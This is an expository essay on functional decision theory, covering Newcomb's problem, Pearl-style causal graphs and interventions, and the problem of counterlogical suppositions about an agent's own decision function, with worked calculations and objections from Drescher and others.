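# Counterfactuals about an agent's own decision function: causal graphs over mathematical facts in functional decision theory

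## Decision theories, causal graphs and impossible suppositions

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Someone who follows it regards her reasoning as the computation of a mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best, rather than which act would. To answer that question, Yudkowsky and Soares use the causal graphs that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for telling causes from correlations, with one node representing the function's output.

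The method relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be the case if something false were true. An everyday example is "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train", where the speaker could have left earlier. But the output of a function is a mathematical fact, as fixed as the sum of two numbers, so an agent who supposes that her function returns a different output is supposing something impossible.

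FDT has two older rivals, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), and all three share a formula. An agent has credences, which are subjective probabilities, and she attaches a number, a utility, to each outcome according to how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act *a* is then a weighted average:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and the theories disagree only about how to read the "if". A follower of EDT reads P(*o* if *a*) as the ordinary conditional probability P(*o* | *a*), the credence she would have in the outcome if she learned that she had done *a*. A follower of CDT counts only what the act would cause. The two readings usually agree, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a coin of unknown bias to show how they can differ. If the first toss lands heads, heads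 on the second becomes more probable, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which EDT and CDT part ways comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque, and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one box, left it empty if the forecast was two, and went away. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, such forecasts have been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this. The payoffs in dollars are:

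| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of utility, and let the 99% hold whichever choice she makes. A follower of EDT treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. Given that she takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99; given that she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01. So:

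- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the evidential value of one-boxing as 999,000, but get the correct figure, 990,000, when they apply FDT to the same odds. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) has both figures right.) With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

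A follower of CDT takes both boxes. The forecast has already been made, so nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If her credence that it is full is *p*, the expected value of taking only that box is 1,000,000*p* dollars, and that of taking both is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever *p* is. This argument relies on dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one act over another if it does better in every state she cannot influence.

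Philosophers have never agreed on Newcomb's problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking two. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do get rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, so winning the million dollars is no evidence of being rational. Some of them grant that a sensible person who saw the problem coming would train herself to be a one-boxer, since that training would cause a favourable forecast. They still hold that once the boxes are in front of her, taking only one is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares find this position unstable. They argue that if an agent benefits from having become a one-boxer, a good theory should have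 her take one box without any training.

### Causal graphs and interventions

CDT needs a way to compute what an act would cause, and Pearl's causal graphs provide one. A causal graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for something that can take different values, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop.

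*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise and fall together because hot weather increases both. The graph has arrows from temperature to sales and to crime, but none between sales and crime. In an illustration with invented numbers, half of all days are hot. Sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones, and crime is high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones.

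Suppose someone learns that sales are high today. Since 90% of high-sales days are hot, her probability of high crime becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If she learned instead that sales were low, the same reasoning would give 0.26. This is called conditioning, and it changes her beliefs about what sort of day it is without changing anything in the world.

Now suppose instead that the city shuts every ice cream shop. Sales are low, but their being low is no longer a sign of cool weather, because the weather had no part in it. Pearl represents this by surgery on the graph. He sets the node for sales to "low" by hand, deletes every arrow that leads into it, and recomputes whatever lies downstream. Nothing lies downstream of sales here, so half the days are still hot and the probability of high crime is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, exactly what it was before anyone touched the shops. Such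 a change is an intervention, and Pearl writes it with the do-operator:

P(high crime | sales low) = 0.26, but P(high crime | do(sales low)) = 0.5

The graph splits the joint probability of temperature *z*, sales *x* and crime *y* into P(*z*) P(*x* | *z*) P(*y* | *z*). When we intervene on sales, the surgery removes P(*x* | *z*), which describes how sales depend on temperature, and leaves the other two factors unchanged.

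When arrows do lead out of the node, the change travels along them. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, retells an example of Pearl's in which rain and a sprinkler both wet a pavement, and the water makes it slippery. Someone who sees a wet pavement should think rain more likely, but someone who pours a bucket of water over it should expect it to be slippery without revising her opinion about rain. The example also shows how people find out which way an arrow points. They can pour water on the pavement and see that no rain follows, or seed the clouds and see that the pavement gets wet. An arrow in an ordinary causal graph is in effect a prediction about an experiment that someone could carry out.

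In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist's graph has a node for the agent's predisposition, with arrows to her act and to the forecast. Another arrow runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together determine the payoff. To evaluate one-boxing, a follower of CDT sets the act to "one box" and cuts the arrow from predisposition to act. This changes the payoff but not the forecast, which lies on the other branch, so *p* stays the same. This is the dominance argument in graphical form. A follower of EDT leaves the graph whole and conditions on the act. She treats the act as evidence of its cause, as the person on the street treats a wet pavement, and so infers the predisposition from the act and the contents of the box from the predisposition.

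### Functions, programs and physical systems

FDT keeps the surgery but performs it on a different node. That node is easier to identify if we distinguish between a function, a program and a physical system, which everyday talk about "what a computer does" conflates.

A mathematical function is just a mapping from each input to exactly one output. Addition, for example, maps the pair 6288 and 1048 to 7336. A program is a procedure for finding the output, and different programs can compute the same function: one adds column by column and carries the tens, while another starts at 6288 and counts up 1048 times. A physical system, such as a pocket calculator or a clerk with a pencil, runs a program and can fail. If a cosmic ray strikes a circuit and the calculator displays 7335, the calculator is wrong and the sum is still 7336.

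An agent's decision function maps her information, which here includes her beliefs and goals, to her choice. Her brain computes this function, but other physical systems may compute it too. If a predictor forecasts her choice by building a good model of her, the model computes the same function or something very close to it. The model may run a different program on quite different hardware, since the forecast only requires its outputs to match hers.

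Under FDT, an agent chooses the output of her decision function that would have the best results wherever that function is computed. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), these computations have the same result for logical rather than causal reasons, and the agent keeps their results the same even in her counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between a function and every process that would behave differently if the function's output were different. In Newcomb's problem the forecast is such a process, so an agent who follows FDT and imagines returning "two boxes" also imagines that the predictor very probably left the opaque box empty, and she therefore takes only the opaque box.

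Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher's 2006 work among the forerunners of this idea. Another forerunner was Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which considered what would follow if a program returned one output rather than another, both for programs that call it and for programs that call a different program with the same outputs. This became updateless decision theory, so named because the agent does not update her probabilities on what she observes before choosing. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory added the output of an abstract computation to Pearl's diagrams, and FDT does the same.

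### An output that could not have been different

The supposition "if the function's output were different" is a problem because a function's output on a given input could not have been different. The sum of 6288 and 1048, for example, is necessarily 7336. A calculator might have displayed 7337, or people might have used the numeral "7336" for another number, but neither would change the sum. The same is true of decision functions. If an agent's function returns "one box" on the information she has, it does so necessarily, so "if it returned 'two boxes'" describes something impossible.

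Philosophers call a counterfactual whose if-clause could not have been true a counterpossible. When the if-clause contradicts logic or mathematics, as it does here, the narrower term is counterlogical. An agent who follows FDT reasons with a counterlogical whenever she considers an option she will not end up choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

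Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a way to avoid the impossible supposition. The agent might suppose that she runs a different function, rather than that her own function has a different output. This is possible, since people do differ in how they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor modelled the function she actually runs. For the forecast to change along with her, she must imagine the predictor treating her actual function as though it behaved like the new one, which is again impossible. The reply seems too quick for Newcomb's problem, where the agent could imagine having been a different sort of person early enough for the predictor to notice. It is stronger where two systems compute the same function without any shared history, as in their example of two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens. No earlier change to one would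 have affected the other.

Yudkowsky had already tried to turn the charge of relying on impossible suppositions against CDT. If the predictor's simulation and the agent carry out the same computation, then a causal theorist who holds the forecast fixed while varying the act is imagining one computation with two different outputs. That is also impossible, and the causal theorist can see this, whereas the follower of timeless decision theory does not yet know which of her imagined worlds are impossible. Yudkowsky fairly states the causal theorist's reply, which is to imagine that some outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the button for one box. That could happen, because a body can depart from the output of the function it normally computes, just as a calculator can misprint a sum. CDT can therefore rely only on possible suppositions, which FDT cannot do.

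The appeal to ignorance is more promising as a defence of FDT than as an attack on CDT. Mathematicians reason about conjectures before anyone has proved or refuted them, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". A deliberating agent is in a similar position, because the output of her decision function is already settled but she has not worked it out. Uncertainty about something that logic or mathematics has already settled is called logical uncertainty. But someone can be unsure whether a sum comes to 7336 or 7337 without knowing what else would be true if it came to 7337. An agent choosing between options needs to know this kind of thing.

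FDT's method raises three questions. What goes into the graph in each case, and what changes when an agent intervenes to set the output of her decision function? Do the method's suppositions make sense, given that on one standard account every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, including those FDT needs to be false? And can an agent's credences about mathematical facts she has not yet worked out justify what FDT has her suppose about them?

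## Two calculators and a mathematical fact in a causal graph

Pearl's graphs usually describe physical things such as weather and pavements, so a node for the output of a function needs some justification. Yudkowsky argues for such nodes with an example about two pocket calculators, starting from what people believe rather than what they choose. He published the argument in two 2009 blog posts, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, and expanded it in his longer 2010 work.

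### The independence rule

Besides the nodes with arrows into it, each node in a causal graph depends on a background factor, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. The background factors must be statistically independent of one another. Statisticians call this the Markov condition, and it has a consequence for what an observer should believe. Take two nodes, neither of which influences the other. Their common ancestors are the nodes from which arrows lead to both, whether directly or through other nodes. If an observer knows the values of all the common ancestors, and knows nothing about any common descendant, her credences about the two nodes must be independent:

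P(*A* and *B* | ancestors) = P(*A* | ancestors) × P(*B* | ancestors)

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper and sends them in envelopes to helpers in Mongolia and on Neptune. Each helper rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. A graph with no node for the first roll treats the two totals as independent. A total of 10 in Mongolia has probability 1/12, and so does a total of 4 on Neptune, so this graph gives the combination a probability of 1/144. The combination is actually impossible, because a total of 10 in Mongolia means that both envelopes contain at least a 4, which makes the total on Neptune at least 5.

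Adding a node for the first roll, with arrows to both totals, removes the error. An observer who saw the first roll can treat the totals as independent again, because she is still unsure only about two separate dice. Yudkowsky treats an unexplained correlation as a sign that the graph is incomplete. If two coins in distant places landed the same way a thousand times in a row, people would look for a hidden connection.

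### Mars and Venus

Suppose a factory on Earth makes two calculators and sets both to multiply 123 by 456. Before one goes to Mars and the other to Venus, an observer inspects them transistor by transistor but does not work out the product. She knows everything physical that the calculators have in common, so by the independence rule her credences about the two displays should be independent. Yet if she hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too, without waiting for a signal to travel between the planets.

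Knowing the physical starting conditions removes the correlation between the dice but not between the calculators, because she can know the calculators' starting conditions completely and still be unsure what follows from them. A reasoner who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would already know the product, so she would have no correlation to explain.

In the 2010 version of the example, the calculators multiply 678 by 987, and a reliable source tells the observer that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She has credence 0.5 that the first display will show 669186, and the same credence that the second will. If the displays were independent, she would have credence 0.25 that the first will show 669186 and the second 669168. A ticket paying 100 dollars in that event would then be worth 25 dollars to her, but nobody who trusted the calculators would pay even ten cents for it.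 She would pay 2 dollars for a ticket that pays 2.10 dollars if the first shows 669186 *or* the second shows 669168, since one of these is bound to happen. Under independence, that ticket would be worth only about 1.58 dollars.

Yudkowsky repairs the graph by adding a node for the product, with an arrow to each display. Write *m* for the product, *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the displays, and *c* for the known state of the calculators. Then, summing over the possible products:

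P(*d*₁, *d*₂ | *c*) = Σ P(*m*) × P(*d*₁ | *m*, *c*) × P(*d*₂ | *m*, *c*)

The probability that both displays show 669186 is now 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5, and the probability of a mismatch is zero. The displays are independent given the product, so the graph satisfies the rule again. The factory's node cannot make the displays independent, because the observer already knows everything about the factory.

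The observer can learn the product only from something physical that its node points to, such as a third calculator, arithmetic on paper or the workings of her own brain.

Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies with a forced choice between two gambles. In one, the chooser dies if the product is 669186. In the other, she dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so her chance of dying is 15/16. A sensible person who cannot do the multiplication in time takes the first gamble, and enough choices of this kind would reveal a credence close to 0.5. This shows that people can have usable credences about arithmetic. Yudkowsky leaves open how they should arrive at them, which general theories of logical uncertainty try to answer.

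### Calculators that make mistakes

The node also helps when calculators are unreliable. Suppose that three of them perform the same calculation, and two show 17 while one shows 18. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 17. To put a number on this, assume that each calculator is right with probability 0.9, that errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, and that the calculators err independently. A particular wrong answer then has probability 0.1/9, or about 0.011. If the observer begins with credence 0.5 in each of 17 and 18, she compares:

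- if the answer is 17: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.0090
- if the answer is 18: 0.011 × 0.011 × 0.9 ≈ 0.00011

The first is 81 times the second, so her credence in 17 rises to 81/82, or about 0.988. She can then use the graph to predict the display of a fourth calculator that she has not yet read, which she expects to show 17 with probability about 0.889. The displays she has read are evidence about the product, and so about the other display, just as one symptom of a disease is evidence about another.

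Yudkowsky was not sure that this was the right graph. A calculator with a faulty circuit might instead be correctly doing a different calculation, in which case the observer is uncertain which mathematical fact determines what it displays. The philosopher William MacAskill later used an example with calculators to raise the problem of which function a device computes.

### From beliefs to interventions

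The calculator example gives a good reason to think that a reasoner of limited powers who organises her beliefs in a causal graph should include nodes for calculations she has not carried out. Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about calculations follows the same rules of dependence as uncertainty about causes. He denies that including these nodes commits him to the view that the product exists somewhere and acts on the screens.

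Timeless decision theory puts such a node to a further use, since the agent evaluates her options by intervening on the output of her own computation. As *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has it, she chooses the act *a* with the highest value of:

Σ U(*o*) × P(this computation returns *a* □→ *o* | rest of universe)

The boxed arrow marks a counterfactual, which she works out by surgery on the graph. An example from Gary Drescher, one of FDT's forerunners, shows why she needs surgery. An agent has several options, of which the sixth is worth 6 and the seventh is worth 7. She has already evaluated the seventh and is now considering the sixth. Since she knows that she always picks the best option, she might infer that if she picked the sixth, it must be worth at least 7. Surgery blocks this inference by cutting the arrows into the output, so she can't draw conclusions about why she would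 have picked the sixth.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* addresses the criticism that this method builds in the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that a change to one instance of a computation changes all the others. Yudkowsky answers with the calculator example. Suppose the agent has read both her own program and the predictor's, but does not yet know what she will decide. Her act and the contents of the box are still correlated in her beliefs, and neither causes the other, so the graph needs an unobserved common source, for which the obvious candidate is the output of her computation.

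This is a reasonable answer about where the arrows go, but it does not show that intervening on the mathematical fact at their source is meaningful. The calculator example only establishes what an observer would conclude if she *learned* what a display read. People can pour water on a pavement and check whether it rains, but nobody can set 123 × 456 to 56,086 and check what the calculators display. Someone could tamper with both calculators so that they displayed 56,086, but that would be an intervention on the calculators and would leave the product unchanged.

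The correlation can also be recorded without an extra node. Some causal graphs use a dashed line between two nodes to mark correlated background factors, and a dashed line between the displays would show that they agree without adding anything to intervene on. Yudkowsky prefers a node because a graph with dashed lines no longer determines the joint probabilities by itself. That is a good reason to add the node if the goal is prediction, but it does not make intervening on it any more meaningful.

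### Drescher's digit of pi

Even if such interventions make sense, an agent needs to know how far a change in one computation spreads to others. Drescher raised this problem in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). Yudkowsky had told him that computation B depends on computation A if supposing various outputs for A lets us infer something new about B's output. Drescher replied with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

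The predictor runs a flawless simulation to find out whether the agent would take only the large box if she saw a million dollars in it. The predictor also checks whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The digit is too far along for the agent to compute, and her credence that it is zero is 0.1. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of these two conditions is true.

Suppose she sees the million. She can then infer that the digit is not zero if she assumes she takes only the large box, and that it is zero if she assumes she takes both. The digit of pi therefore depends on her decision by Yudkowsky's definition. When she intervenes on her decision, the digit changes with it and the million stays in the box, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

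This must be a mistake, because she has no influence over pi. If many people played with different digits, those disposed to take only the large box would find it full about nine times in ten, and those disposed to take both would find it full about one time in ten.

The definition fails because it does not specify what to hold fixed. When the agent supposes that she takes both boxes, she can change either the digit or the contents of the full box while keeping the other fixed. Changing the contents of the box is more intuitive, but Yudkowsky concedes that her output is "ultimately just as constant" as the digit, and that changing either makes the model equally inconsistent.

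He saw two possible solutions. One was to construct a graph of all mathematics showing which facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning differently from what she learns by looking. In Drescher's case, she learned about the link between her output and the digit by looking at a box. The graph should therefore have arrows to the box from both her output and the digit, so intervening on her output changes the box but not the digit of pi.

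The same approach handles another of Yudkowsky's examples. A reliable informant tells the agent that she and a stranger will make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The "stranger" is actually a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The informant discovered the match by comparing the two choices, so the match is downstream of both, and intervening on the agent's choice changes whether they match but not what the paper says. If the informant had instead studied two programs and shown that they must agree, without knowing what either would return, a change to one program's output should carry over to the other's.

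Drescher doubted that reasoning and looking can be separated so neatly. Someone who reads on a screen that a theorem-proving program has verified a conjecture seems to have learned it both ways. The predictor could also work out from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box will be full, and tell the agent so while her eyes are closed. She would then know a mathematical fact that linked her output to the digit, and the original problem would return. Drescher also suspected that the approach is circular, because the agent must know what depends on what before she can draw the arrows, so she cannot use the arrows to define dependence.

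Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked somewhat ad hoc, but hoped it was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher seems to have the stronger argument. The rule gives the right answer about the digit, but we chose it because we already knew that answer. Drescher added that anyone with a general method for working out mathematical counterfactuals could use it directly to find what would follow if her function returned "one box", and would not need the graph. Wei Dai replied that updateless decision theory did roughly that.

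### Arrows between mathematical facts

A complete graph of mathematics would need arrows from some logical nodes to others. Early readers complained that Yudkowsky's graphs put logical nodes only at the top, as uncaused sources of physical events, and did not show how one computation affects another. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges this gap, and the cases it leaves open include computations that depend on other computations and computations that reason about others without simulating them. The second kind matters for Newcomb's problem because a predictor might forecast a choice by proving something about the agent rather than running a copy of her.

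Logic does not determine which way such arrows should point. "If not A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then A", and commenters on Drescher's post objected that a graph of mathematical implications would be full of loops, which Pearl's method forbids. For example, 246 × 456 is twice 123 × 456. If the arrow runs from the smaller product to the larger, setting the smaller to 56,086 changes the larger from 112,176 to 112,172. If the arrow runs the other way, the larger product stays at 112,176. Both graphs can represent the same credences, and no experiment could distinguish them.

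Yudkowsky suggested keeping two layers. Mathematical beliefs would form an upper layer in which inferences run in both directions, and physical events would form an ordinary causal graph below. An agent who intervened on her output would first work out its consequences in the upper layer, then work out their effects in the lower one. This removes the need to choose a direction, and a change to either product would change the other. But her output would also "control" every mathematical fact she can link to it by reasoning alone, including digits of pi.

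Another difficulty is that a new proof can change the graph. Suppose an agent knows of no connection between her decision function and another program, so she gives them unconnected nodes. Intervening on her output then leaves the other program's output unchanged. If she later proves that the two always agree, she has to connect the nodes, and the same intervention now changes both outputs. Scientists also redraw causal graphs when they discover an unsuspected cause, but an agent who deliberates by reasoning about computations may prove new things in the process, so what she takes to depend on her choice can change before she makes it.

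Yudkowsky did not claim to have solved these problems. When a commenter could not see how logical implication could act as a causal arrow in Pearl's system, he replied that the system must account for logical uncertainty on purely epistemic grounds. He also pointed out that causal decision theorists generally take their counterfactuals as given, without explaining where they come from, and that the story in a philosophical puzzle usually supplies the causal structure. The comparison with causal decision theorists is fair, but relying on the story works best when it specifies that the predictor ran an exact copy of the agent's program, since the graph then needs only one logical node and no arrows between mathematical facts.

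## Newcomb's problem and the graph of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's early posts left open where arrows between mathematical facts come from. In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares set that question aside by assuming that the agent already has a graph of everything that depends on the output of her decision function. They then define what she should do with the graph. This makes FDT definite enough that we can apply it to Newcomb's problem by hand.

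### The equation

Yudkowsky and Soares describe all three decision theories in the same terms. For each option, an agent alters a copy of her model of the world to represent how things would go if she chose that option. She then picks the option whose copy has the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares call these altered copies hypotheticals and compare them to notes on scratch paper. She builds them from her beliefs, but they are not beliefs themselves, and she can throw them away once she has chosen.

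The theories differ in how she alters the model. Written as equations, the three methods are:

EDT(*P*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*)

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *a* ranges over the agent's options, and "argmax" picks the option that makes the expression after it largest.
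- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and E(*V* | …) is its expected value in the hypothetical that the bar introduces.
- *x* is what the agent has observed, and "Obs" is the variable for her observations.
- *P* is her probability distribution. In FDT it covers the outputs of functions as well as physical events, so it has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability (one hopes) on 7336.
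- *G* is the graph. For a follower of CDT its arrows represent causes. For a follower of FDT they also represent logical, mathematical and computational dependence.
- do(…) is Pearl's surgery on the graph.

CDT's equation also conditions on what the agent has seen, while FDT's includes the observation in the name of the node it intervenes on, so a different observation means intervening on a different node. This matters when what the agent sees depends on her choice, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, but not in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she sees nothing relevant before choosing.

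If the agent's act correlates only with things that the act causes, all three equations recommend the same option. They can recommend different options when the act also correlates with something it doesn't cause, usually because somebody has predicted the act.

### The operator that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted

A simpler equation would do without the graph:

FDT\*(*P*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(*V* | true(FDT(*P*, *x*) = *a*))

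The "true" operator would take any sentence of logic or mathematics and change *P* to describe a scenario in which that sentence is true. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an agent could use it to ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Both were open problems when they wrote. The agent could also ask what the predictor would have forecast if her function had returned "two boxes".

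Yudkowsky and Soares could not define this operator. Ordinary conditioning, the obvious candidate, fails once an agent has worked out that *A* is false, because the probability of *B* given *A* is P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*), and P(*A*) is then zero. Some functional decision theorists hoped that a theory of counterpossibles, which nobody had in 2017, would show how to condition on false mathematical sentences and so give an evidential version of FDT.

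An intervention avoids dividing by zero because the agent overwrites a node's value instead of conditioning on it. To propagate the change, she must also know which other nodes depend on that one, and how. The graph *G* contains this information for one particular node, whereas a "true" operator would have had to work it out for every sentence of mathematics. CDT also requires a ready-made graph, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their equation has "shakier philosophical foundations" than the causal one, because Pearl explained how to discover causal structure and nobody has done the same for the other kinds of dependence.

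### A model that refers to its own output

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) appears on both sides of its own equation, but the equation isn't circular, because the two occurrences stand for different things. The one on the left is the option that the procedure selects. The one inside the do-operator is the name of a node in the agent's model, and Yudkowsky and Soares underline *P*, *G* and *x* there to mark the difference. An agent can have a node for a quantity without knowing its value, as the observer of the two calculators did before she worked out the product. The FDT agent also never has to look up the node's value, because the procedure sets the node to each option in turn.

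The name of the node raises another worry. It mentions *P* and *G*, and *P* and *G* contain the node. If the name had to include the whole model, the model would contain a copy of itself, which would contain a further copy, and so on forever. Computer scientists have a standard way to avoid this regress. A text can specify itself completely if it contains a template and an instruction to apply the template to itself. For example, anyone who obeys the following instruction will write out the whole instruction:

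Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Programmers call this technique quining. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for anything a program can do with a text, there is a program that does it with its own text. An agent's model can therefore have a node that refers to the output of FDT when run on that very model. Kleene's theorem makes this reference legitimate, but it has no bearing on whether the agent can sensibly suppose that the output differs from what it actually is.

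### Newcomb's problem step by step

The FDT graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape as the causal theorist's, but its top node is the output of the agent's decision function instead of her predisposition. Arrows run from this node to her act and to the forecast. Another arrow runs to the forecast from a node for the predictor's accuracy, which takes the value "accurate" with probability 0.99. An arrow runs from the forecast to the opaque box, and arrows run from both the box and the act to the payoff.

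Diagrams like this are often looser than they appear. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists tend to use them as heuristic devices rather than as mathematical objects. Sjölander's remedy is to write an equation for each node, giving its value in terms of the nodes with arrows into it. If *F* is the output of the agent's function and *N* is the predictor's accuracy, the equations for Newcomb's problem are:

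- Act := *F*
- Forecast := *F* if *N* is "accurate", and the other option if it is not
- Box := full if Forecast is "one box", and empty if it is "two boxes"
- *V* := 1,000,000 if Box is full, plus 1,000 if Act is "two boxes"

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. The agent intervenes on a node by deleting its equation, if it has one, and substituting the chosen value for the node in all the other equations.

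She first sets *F* to "one box", which makes her act "one box". The forecast is "one box" with probability 0.99, so the box is full with the same probability. The expected value is 990,000 dollars.

She then starts again from the original model and sets *F* to "two boxes". Her act becomes "two boxes", the forecast is "two boxes" with probability 0.99, and the box is full with probability 0.01. The expected value is 11,000 dollars, so she takes one box.

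A follower of EDT does the same arithmetic, but she has to start unsure what she will do, because she cannot condition on an option she gives zero probability. A follower of FDT does not need this uncertainty, because the equation for the forecast covers both values of *F*, including the one that *F* does not have.

This matters because she soon becomes almost certain that she will take one box, and so 99% certain that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that she should then change her mind and take both. They reply that when she evaluates taking both, she imagines that her function returned "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the opaque box is probably empty. They compare this to thinking that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false.

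So she believes that the box is probably full, but she evaluates taking both boxes using a hypothetical in which it is probably empty. She does not contradict herself, since hypotheticals are not beliefs. But a causal decision theorist will object that her hypothetical is wrong about the box in front of her, and the comparison with scratch paper does not answer this objection. Her choice is justified only if the graph is right to include an arrow from *F* to the forecast.

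Whether that arrow belongs in the graph depends on how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor knows only the agent's profession, and forecasts "one box" because 99% of her colleagues take one box. This predictor could be right 99% of the time, but its forecast would be the same whatever her function returned. Without the arrow, an intervention on *F* changes only her act, and she does better by taking both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers predictors that put people into categories and suggests that FDT may recommend two-boxing against them, in which case it would lose one of its main selling points. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem specifies how often the predictor is right, which is not enough information to draw the graph.

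### Dependency hypotheses

Levinstein and Soares formulate the theory with an older tool from causal decision theory, the dependency hypothesis. This is a list of counterfactuals, one for each option, that together specify how the world depends on what the agent chooses. In CDT each counterfactual has the form "if I did *a*, the world would be in state *s*". In FDT it has the form "if my decision function returned *a* on this input, the world would be in state *s*". The agent then maximises:

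U(*a*) = Σ P(fdt(*p*,*g*) = *a* □→ *s*) × *u*(*o*[*a*, *s*])

Here fdt(*p*,*g*) is the output of her function, the boxed arrow marks a counterfactual, and *o*[*a*, *s*] is the outcome of choosing *a* in state *s*. In their official version, Levinstein and Soares replace the probability of the counterfactual with P(*s* | do(fdt(*p*,*g*) = *a*)), which again requires the graph.

Newcomb's problem has four dependency hypotheses about the opaque box, and followers of the two theories distribute their credence among them differently. As before, *p* is the causal theorist's credence that the box is full.

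| Dependency hypothesis | Credence under CDT | Credence under FDT | Gain from taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full whatever she chooses | *p* | 0 | −1,000 |
| Empty whatever she chooses | 1 − *p* | 0 | −1,000 |
| Full if one box, empty if two | 0 | 0.99 | +999,000 |
| Empty if one box, full if two | 0 | 0.01 | −1,001,000 |

A follower of CDT is certain that her choice makes no difference to what is in the box, so she expects to lose 1,000 dollars by taking only one. A follower of FDT is certain that it does, so she expects to gain 0.99 × 999,000 − 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 979,000 dollars, which is the difference between her expected payoffs of 990,000 from taking one box and 11,000 from taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from such comparisons that dominance cannot decide between the theories, because every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own version of dominance.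 They are right that the argument for two-boxing assumes the causal theorist's credences, but the argument for one-boxing equally assumes the functional theorist's.

To break the deadlock, Levinstein and Soares turn to cases where they expect more agreement. In one, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and will be waiting for her in the city he predicted. She values her life at $1,000. She can buy a truly random coin for $1 and let it decide where she goes. Death is otherwise infallible but cannot predict the coin, so buying it raises her chance of survival from zero to one half.

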